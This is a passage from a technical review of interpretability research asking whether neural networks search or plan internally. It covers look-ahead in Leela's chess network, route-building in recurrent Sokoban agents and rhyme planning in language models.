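| How the program picks a move | Passes per move | Do earlier scores decide later passes? | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest policy probability | 1 | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
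| Evaluates the position after each legal move | About 30 | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Runs Monte Carlo tree search with 400 simulations | Up to about 400 | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Ruoss and colleagues count only the last method, the tree search, as search. But the second method builds the position that follows each legal move and compares them all. It also took about 117 milliseconds per board, as long as the tree search, because it evaluated the positions one at a time.

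The first two methods use different outputs of the network, trained on different targets, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of comparing moves. Ruoss and colleagues found a similar gap among their own networks. With equal amounts of training data, the version that scores every move beat the one-pass version by about 250 points. They suggest that much of this gap may come from the training data, since the one-pass version was trained only on Stockfish's best moves and got no information about how bad the others were.

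They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, because a deeper network might carry out more steps of a search. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. A network that relied on many rounds of search should have kept improving with depth. But the deeper networks were narrower, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the extra layers.

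### One line of play

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines a single pass of Leela's 15-layer policy network. In one of its puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook move somewhere and use it.

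Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that seemed to need look-ahead. The full Leela network had to solve each puzzle, and a weaker version had to fail it. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was only one third move to look for. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The main effects were weaker in the other 17%, so the results apply more to sacrifices than to chess in general.

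For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a pawn. They selected changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference would depend on something more sophisticated than simple rules of thumb. They then used activation patching, copying the internal state for one square from the run on the altered board into the run on the original.

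The researchers measured the effect as the change in the correct move's log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

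The important squares change during the pass. In the example, the altered square matters most in the early layers, then h4, where the rook will land, and finally g6, where the knight will land. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry much of this information from the third move's square to the first's. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing the one entry that links these two squares lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

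Other heads seem to compute the effects of a future move. Their attention follows the way a particular piece moves, so a "rook head" links squares a rook could travel between. When the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece making that move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves. The network therefore appears to use the consequences of a future move. This is stronger evidence than the first result that the steps build on one another, because the consequences depend on which future move the network represents.

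Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the network's internal state, given where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. This shows that the internal state contains information about the third move, and the interventions show that the network uses it. The 92% figure covers only puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line.

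All of this concerns a single line of play, since Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner says they had hoped to find a clear search tree but had to settle for something broader. The network might consider several first moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up, or it might start from an attractive checkmate and work back to a move that prepares it. The second procedure doesn't require comparing alternatives, and the experiments don't distinguish it from the first. Jenner also says the effects are often large, but some puzzles show none.

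### Longer lines and a second line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, by Cruz, extends these experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves (the player's third and fourth turns). Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

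How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of captures. The fifth move's square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured on the square where the third move had landed, but hardly any when the fifth move recaptured on the fourth move's square. The same patterns mattered at the third move, and to some extent at the seventh, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances.

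This regularity doesn't show that the network builds the line one move at a time. The head in layer 12 sometimes carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. In some puzzles it also links the fifth move's square to the third's, but an attention head processes all its inputs at once, so it can't use the result of one transfer in the other. Other layers might still build the line in sequence.

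Cruz also tested whether the network considers two lines, using 609 puzzles selected from about 4 million. In each puzzle, the network had to give two first moves a probability of at least 30% each and be confident about how both lines would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching one square would damage only one line.

Suppose the network slightly prefers line A to line B. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and patching A's did the same for B. Patching the landing square of B's third move often helped A too. The network thus uses the continuations of at least two candidate moves, which the earlier evidence did not show. However, the four groups that Cruz reports are small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

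The network may also shift from one line to the other without comparing them before the output. The policy probabilities have to add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probability of all the others. Suppose A has 50%, B has 40% and the remaining moves share 10%. If an intervention divides B's weight by e, or about 2.7, and changes nothing else, A rises to 67% and its log odds increase by 0.7, even though its score hasn't changed. The network could have evaluated the two lines separately, with the comparison happening only in the final conversion to probabilities.

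Cruz's analysis of the head in layer 12 fits this explanation, because the head seemed to process the two lines independently. One-shot scoring would look the same if each first move's score reflected its likely continuation. This would count as search on the inclusive view. Cruz is more cautious and concedes that the experiments can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

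Jenner described an informal test to Filan that avoids the problem with probabilities. In a few puzzles with two ways of starting a checkmate, the researchers looked at the network's evaluation of the position instead of its choice of move. The evaluation stayed high when they blocked one of the winning moves and fell sharply when they blocked both. Jenner took this as a sign that the network combines the two lines through something like a maximum or a logical "or". But a sum with a ceiling would behave the same way if either line alone were enough to bring the evaluation close to that ceiling. The researchers never turned the test into a full experiment.

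### Preferences after each layer

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, follows all the legal moves through the network. The researchers take the internal state after a given layer, remove the contributions of all later layers, and pass the state to the part of the network that normally produces the policy. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. The method is a version of the "logit lens", which researchers first used on language models.

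Sandmann and colleagues had the policies from the network's different layers play each other. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and the policy after layer 14 is the network's normal output.

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, then hardly at all between layers 5 and 10, and then by more than 1,100 points in the last four layers. The policy's ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking until around layer 12, but the policy is about as decisive in the middle of the network as at the end. The later layers therefore reorder the moves rather than just strengthen an early favourite.

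In one puzzle, the winning move is a knight sacrifice that leads to mate. The early layers prefer captures, and the favourite then changes several times:

| After layer | Knight sacrifice | Queen check | Rook move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| 14 | 88% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The queen check loses the queen for nothing. A human player might go through similar stages by considering the check, finding the refutation and moving on to another idea. But the table isn't enough to show that the network searched, because a network could produce the same numbers without any score affecting what it examines next.

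### Solutions that the last layer overrides

Sometimes the network favours the right move partway through a pass and then switches to another. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in most of them the network plays a quiet move instead.

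The look-ahead still seems to work in these puzzles. The third move's square matters as before, and a probe identifies it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The head in layer 12 also contributes to the solution. The test used puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the head's link between the third and first moves' squares displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together did so in 9.8%.

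Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers make safe moves more likely. To test this, they measured how strongly the network's move probabilities favoured moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They then calculated which change to the internal state would weaken that tendency, and added it at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting.

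The intervention supports their explanation, but it doesn't isolate the override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so making a network play more of them would help even where it had no solution to recover. The change also led the network to fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, while it gained 519.

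Leela's value output, which predicts the result of the game, can also be used to compare the two moves. The researchers ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move that the policy preferred. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move. One-shot scoring of these positions in further passes would therefore usually favour a move that the single pass rejects.

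For example, in a puzzle where White can force mate by giving up the queen, the final policy gives a 29% probability to the sacrifice and 64% to a different queen capture. When the network is run separately on the position after each move, its value output puts White's chance of winning at 100% after the sacrifice and 0.3% after the other capture. Before either move, it puts the chance at only 12%. The extra pass has an easier task because it starts from the board after the sacrifice and can use all 15 layers to compute what follows.

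The value output also casts doubt on whether the network takes a maximum over its possible moves. If it did, it should rate a puzzle position about as highly as the position after the best move. In forgotten puzzles, the average predicted chance of winning is 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. The first figure is close to 23.0%, the average over all legal moves weighted by the policy's probabilities, though the network could have reached such a figure without considering the moves separately.

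Leela's external search usually finds the forgotten solutions. By design, it plays none of them when it evaluates only one position. It plays 53.7% with a budget of eight positions and 99.1% with 2,048. Here scores certainly decide what the program examines next. At each position, it follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found below that move so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that position, and c is about 1.7 early in the search. Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

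Suppose the program has tried each of the two queen moves once. The rejected sacrifice gets 1 + 1.7 × 0.29 × √2/2, or about 1.3, while the other capture gets −0.99 + 1.7 × 0.64 × √2/2, or about −0.2. The next evaluation goes to a position below the sacrifice, even though the policy preferred the other move. (The real program makes some further adjustments.)

### Why changing preferences don't prove score-guided expansion

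| Experiment | Several candidates? | Scores? | Steps? | Do scores decide what comes next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, one pass per move | Yes, outside the network | Yes | None between passes | No |
| Jenner and colleagues | One line only | Only the effect on the first move | Some evidence along the line | Not tested |
| Cruz | Two lines | Effects on both first moves | Some evidence along each line | Not tested |
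| Sandmann and colleagues | All legal moves | Yes, after every layer | Preferences change with depth | Not tested |

The changing preferences may look like evidence for the last column, but a simple network without any score-guided expansion could produce them too. Suppose it has three parts that all start from the board. The first rewards captures and finishes in an early layer. The second rewards checks and finishes in the middle. The third follows the likely continuation of every move, which takes longer, and finishes late. Each part adds its points to a running total:

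| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the early layers | 3 | 1 | 0 | A |
| After the middle layers | 3 | 5 | 0 | B |
| After the late layers | 3 | 5 | 7 | C |

The favourite changes twice, but the third part would have followed the same continuations whether A had scored 0 or 100 at the start. This is one-shot scoring, because the candidates were the legal moves throughout and their scores were added in stages only because some took more layers to compute. A part that rewards safe moves can override the favourite in the same way if it adds its points last.

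The intermediate preferences also come from the researchers' own procedure, which removes the later layers and applies the policy calculation early. The network never does this in normal use, so its later layers may not use anything that corresponds to those probabilities. To show that they do, researchers would have to change one move's score partway through a pass and find different continuations in the later layers, as in the test on the 27-line puzzle.

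One steering experiment by Sandmann and colleagues comes fairly close to testing whether early scores guide later expansion. They pushed the network towards attacking the opponent's king as early as layer 2, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. If early preferences decided which lines the network explored, the correct move should have become more probable through the middle layers. But its probability there stayed close to its level without steering, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. The early push seems to have worked mainly by weakening the override. This is only mild evidence against score-guided expansion in these puzzles, because the researchers changed a general preference, not the score of a particular move, and they tracked the correct move's probability without checking which continuations the network represented.

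## What changes when a network can repeat its own steps?

The chess network in the previous section runs each of its 15 layers once per move. A recurrent network can run the same layers again on its own results. Researchers have closely studied one such design on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels are 10 × 10 grids with walls along the edges.

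### The DRC architecture

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan from rewards alone, without being given the rules of the game or a search procedure. Their design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, encodes the board and passes it through a short stack of layers several times before each move. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times. Each run is a "tick". If x is the encoded board and s is the internal state left over from the previous move, the new state is

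s′ = f(f(f(s, x), x), x),

where f is one run through the three layers. The network chooses its move from s′ and also carries s′ forward, so its work on the next move starts where this one ended.

Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them with the same weights everywhere, using the 3 × 3 block around each square. Information therefore moves one square per layer, or nine squares per move, except through some averages and maxima that the network takes over the whole board. To build a longer route square by square, the network has to keep computing over several moves.

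After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A ResNet, a deep network with no recurrence, solved 96%, and three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%.

Repeating steps within a move was not essential. On harder levels, a version with nine different layers that ran once per move learned more slowly but finished at 94%, against 91.5% for the standard version. The nine-layer version still repeats its steps over the course of a game, though, because it carries its state from one move to the next.

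*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of carrying a network's state from one move to the next. The Sokoban networks ran each layer once per move and used about the same amount of computation whether or not they kept their state. Those that kept it did best with two to four layers. Those that started afresh on every move needed more layers and, with the largest budget, were still improving at 16, but they never performed as well as the networks that kept their state. A two-layer network that kept its state began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves.

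### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues also held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. The network then solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium levels, which a smaller network had failed to solve in ten attempts each.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC, with 1.29 million parameters, and found a similar effect. Six extra steps (54 more layer runs) raised the share of medium levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and more steps did not raise it further. With the six steps, the network newly solved 6.87% of the levels but failed 2.23% that it had solved without them.

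The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In one level, the network normally starts by pushing one box a square to the right, which makes it impossible to get another box to its target. After six extra steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. Across the levels that the network solved only with extra time, the first three boxes reached their targets later than they did without it, and the fourth sooner.

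Levels that needed more extra steps tended to have longer solutions, but the number of extra steps was only weakly related to how many positions the A* algorithm had to examine. This pattern is consistent with a network that extends routes a little at a time, but it doesn't show that scores guide the extension. A network that extended every route without evaluating any of them would also benefit from extra steps.

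Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the DRC with a ResNet that had more than twice as many parameters and ran more layers per move. The DRC solved 42.8% of the hardest levels and the ResNet solved 26.2%. But when they compared versions of the two networks that did equally well on ordinary levels, the DRC had no special advantage on harder ones.

The ResNet also represented a plan. A probe could read future box movements from its layers about as accurately as from the DRC's state. The ResNet built this plan mostly in its early and middle layers, but it had to start from scratch on every move, so the plan didn't improve as play went on.

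### Moves that gain time

Each move slightly reduces the DRC's reward, yet it often walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Most of these circles begin in the first five moves of a level, and giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move removes about 75% of them.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also waited until the network was about to walk in a circle, then held it still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps as it had after circling. The network therefore seems to benefit from the computation rather than the walking. In a later version of the study, they penalized standing still less than moving during training, and the network replaced many of its circles with standing still.

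The circles also tend to start when the plan is poor. The researchers measured plans by F1, a score out of 100% that is lowered by both wrong predictions and missed ones. On hard levels, plans had an average F1 of 51% at the start of a circle, versus 68% at similar times in other games. They then improved by 0.96 points per step, versus 0.60 elsewhere.

This resembles a search that continues until it finds a good enough answer. Such a search would satisfy the weaker version of the strict view, which requires only that earlier results affect when the process stops. But a probe trained to detect whether the network was walking in a circle did badly, so the researchers have not found an internal signal that controls the delay.

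### Reading the plan from the board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, uses probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Each probe's input is only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for that square. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

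In levels designed to show this, the routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and the network often extends several routes at once. When the researchers gave the network five extra steps (15 ticks), the arrows predicted its later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy.

The network also revises its routes. In one level, it first plans to push a box down a corridor, which would cut the player off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, it replaces this route with a longer one. In other levels, the network initially routes two boxes to the same target and then redirects one.

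Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and the network found another way round. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in some levels but not in others. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished.

The corridor example is better evidence of evaluation than the added walls. A new wall changes the input, so the network could be computing a new plan for a new board. In the corridor, the plan changes while the board stays the same. However, these are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often the network corrects itself. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found a level in which their DRC tries indefinitely to put two boxes on one target.

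### Altering the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues used two sets of 200 levels, one for changing the player's route and one for changing a box's route. Each level had a short solution, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's internal state so that it represented the squares on the short route as "never" and one square as pointing towards the long route. They counted a trial as successful if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size in random directions.

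| Layer changed | Player takes the long way | Same test, random change | Box takes the long way | Same test, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans clearly affect what the network does. When the researchers marked only the start of the long route, the network filled in the rest, so later parts of a route depend on earlier parts. But writing "never" on a square removes an option rather than lowering its score, so the test, like deleting move C from the 27-line puzzle, can't show whether scores guide expansion.

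### How a path grows

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the plan in the network's individual channels. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares. The three layers have 96 channels, and 59 of them store parts of routes. For example, a strong signal on a square in a "box right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from there. Some channels store moves for roughly the next ten steps and others store later moves, so the network can represent a plan in which two boxes cross the same square in different directions at different times.

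When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

The weights between the channels work as a rule for extending a route. If a box moves right from one square, the rule adds a push to the right on the next. Weaker weights add turns, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them. Another set of weights extends routes backward from the targets. Negative signals stop the extension at targets and obstacles.

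The researchers used this account to improve the network. It could originally solve a type of zigzag level only up to 15 × 15 squares, because the signal fades along long routes. They multiplied the weights that update and maintain its state by 1.2, which let it solve these levels up to 25 × 25. Larger increases could make the network get stuck on wrong routes.

Where two routes would move a box in different directions, the signals for those directions suppress each other and the stronger one persists. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally drops one within a few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that carry this suppression, both routes stayed active. They found similar rules for extending routes in four more DRCs trained from different starting weights, and a similar competition between directions in most of them.

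### Is the signal a score?

The strength of a signal affects which route survives, so it is a score in the broad sense used so far. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to an estimate of how much reward an action will bring, which is what a score usually means in a game-playing program. They also point out that the signals don't reflect a route's length, although a longer route should have a weaker signal because each step reduces the reward.

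The network normally takes short routes only because they usually connect first. Researchers showed this in a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. When they started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each, it took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also looked for separate values for different plans and found no such pattern. The DRC does estimate its total future reward, but probably by counting the squares the player will step on. The path signals carry some information about whether a route is open and how well it connects, but they aren't values for complete plans. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe these signals as a learned value function and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

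### Does an evaluation decide what comes next?

A sceptic could say that the network only spreads activation, the way water floods a maze by flowing down every open passage at once without comparing them. Much of what the DRC does fits this description. It extends many segments in parallel, and in the test with the 13-square and 7-square routes, it extended both without guidance before choosing one.

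The backtracking described earlier, in which the network builds a second branch only after the first reaches a dead end, is harder to explain this way. Suppose that at a junction the signal for going up is 5 and the signal for turning right is 2, and each positive signal is subtracted from the other. This leaves 3 for up and −3 for right, so only the upper branch grows. If that branch hits a wall and a signal of −4 returns to the junction, the signal for going up falls from 5 to 1. The subtraction then leaves −1 for up and 1 for right, so the right-hand branch begins to grow.

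These numbers are invented and the real network is more complicated, but they show the difference. The DRC starts on the right-hand branch only after the upper one fails, whereas water would have entered the right-hand passage from the start, whatever happened in the upper one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the effect of negative signals more broadly, on 512 levels. They selected cases where part of a route lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9% in those for nearer moves. They think the second figure is lower partly because negative signals in those channels also serve other purposes, such as competition between directions.

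This confirms that bad signals weaken the routes next to them, but the researchers didn't check in each case whether a different route would have grown instead. The evidence for this comes mainly from the one level they studied in detail, where forcing the wall's signal to be positive may also have marked the wall as passable. A cleaner test would be to weaken the upper branch at the junction, leave the wall alone, and see whether the right-hand branch grows.

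On balance, the evidence suggests that earlier evaluations change which path segments the DRC builds next, at least where a stronger branch holds back a weaker one. This is a limited form of score-guided expansion. The most important feedback is that a route is blocked, and most segments grow without waiting for feedback.

The process also takes longer than a single move. In the detailed example, the route reaches the dead end during the sixth step, after the network has run its layers at least 45 times, and the backtracking comes later still. The DRC is therefore little evidence that a chess network could do the same in 15 layers.

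### Small networks and a puzzle on a grid

It is also unclear how far these findings extend beyond Sokoban. The DRC is tiny by current standards, and its design suits the puzzle unusually well. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, and each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, just as a box moves from one square to the next. The same rule for extending a path can therefore work anywhere on the board, whereas the options in a language task have no such layout. Even for the DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan.

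*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) extends some of the results to a transformer that repeats one block of layers before each move, much as looped language models do before each token. On Sokoban, it solved about twice as many levels as an unlooped transformer with 16 times as many parameters. In the levels it solved, it ran more loops when more pushes remained, and probes predicted the best future pushes more accurately after each loop.

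These results make it less likely that gradual plan-building depends on the DRC's particular design, though they also come from Sokoban. Rusch and colleagues did not test whether the network's evaluations guide what it builds next. They did program it to stop looping once its move probabilities had almost stopped changing, so its results determine when it stops.

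## What do language models do before they write the next word?

A language model has no board on which researchers can look for a plan. It writes only one token per forward pass, so many of its choices may need no plan. To learn what happens within a pass, researchers look for cases where the right next token depends on something the model hasn't written, such as an intermediate result or the last word of a line.

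*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers trained a more readable network to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons. Many of this network's 30 million features respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt, then tested their account by changing features in the original model.

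In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answers "Austin", and its internal state represents Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". A single pass can therefore work out one result and use it to get the next, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. The second step depends on the first, but the model isn't choosing among options, so the example shows serial depth without search.

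The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, so their examples are selected successes.

### A rhyme before the line

In another example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

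The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the model end a line with a word unrelated to the rhyme, such as "green", by inserting that word. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

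This is look-ahead, because the model represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their tools may have missed the plan, or the model may not have had one.

### Are the end words compared?

"Rabbit" and "habit" are both candidates, and the strength of each word's features acts as its score. But Lindsey and colleagues describe no step that compares the two. Suppressing "rabbit" would leave "habit" ahead whether some part of the network compared them or each word's features only raised that word's probability in the final output. The chess experiments on two lines of play had the same ambiguity.

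There is also no sign that the model found either word by evaluating the other. Both came from the sound of the first line, and "habit" was active before anyone suppressed "rabbit". One could test for score-guided expansion by weakening "rabbit" in an early layer and checking whether a new end word appears in a later one. The model may have little need for such expansion here, since few common words rhyme with "grab it" and it could have learned them in training.

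The model also can't change what it stored at the line break, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. It can use that state while writing the second line, but if the line starts badly, any new plan has to form at a later token.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives that a model represents but doesn't use. They trained small transformers to read a list of connections and write a path from a start to a goal. Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, with no shared nodes that could let one path reveal another. The researchers compressed the model's internal state from before it answered into a short code, then measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

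With standard next-token training, on puzzles with four-node paths, the code held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model didn't write as about the decoy. With six-node paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The models therefore keep some information about an alternative answer. But they could do so without scoring or comparing anything, for example by expanding from the start in every direction, as the graph networks described earlier did. The measurement also doesn't show that the models used the information.

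### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. The researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

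Their test for planning is strict. A feature has to point to a particular later word, and suppressing that feature has to change the next word, remove the later word from the output, and change something in between.

Gemma-2-2B sometimes passed this test when writing code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in the code. A feature for that 1 was active several tokens early, when the model chose a comma that let it add the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. The model improvised on other tasks and on other tokens in the same task.

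In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal state over many first lines that ended in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times that difference at a single token near the end of a first line usually switched the second line to the new rhyme. In one case, a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light".

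These results conflict less than they seem to, because Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word and Maar and colleagues looked for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues could switch the rhyme in every model by changing the state at the last word of the first line. But changing the stored sound of "wing" to that of "light" is much like editing the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should then produce the new rhyme, even if it chooses the word at the last moment.

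The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose one with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The second lines had therefore been leading up to their rhymes, even in the smallest models, though the effect was weaker there.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a different test on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They pushed the model towards a new rhyme and let it write a new line. Then they removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model finish each while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the changes to the earlier words had not made the new rhyme much more likely.

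The model mostly began the second line without a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it needed from the first line. A few short phrases were exceptions, such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before the phrase began.

The same models planned better over a distance of one word. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar planned words made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong article. This shows a single planned word affecting the one before it, with no sign that the model chose that word from several candidates.

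Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested where models store the rhyme, using more than ten sizes of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the state at the line break. Replacing that state with the one from a couplet with a different rhyme had almost no effect in any model except Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In that model, a few attention heads around layer 30 copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break, and the model reads it from there. The other models keep reading it from the last word.

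That 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Information about a rhyme can apparently be present at the line break without the model using it. But the location alone doesn't show whether a model plans, since a model could read the rhyme from the first line and still prepare for it.

Most of these studies found more planning in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly gives "a" a higher probability than "an", the training text still supplies "an", and the model predicts the next word from there. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning.

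### Choosing the best item on a list

In the rhyme studies, researchers have to discover the candidates. An informal experiment from 2024 avoided this problem by listing them in the prompt. It treated internal search as computing an argmax, which is one-shot scoring. Each candidate consisted of a position and a row of digits, and its score was the digit at that position, counting from zero:

| Candidate | Position | Digits | Score |
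|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The correct answer here is C. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed. GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instruction came before the list but none if the instruction came after.

The order of the instruction and the candidates matters because a transformer processes each token using only earlier ones. If the instruction comes first, the model can compute each candidate's score at that candidate's own position, using the same weights every time. At the last position, it then only has to find the highest score. If the instruction comes last, it can't affect how the model processes the candidates, so the model must compute all the scores at the few positions that remain. Doing this at a single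 position would require a separate copy of the scoring weights for each candidate.

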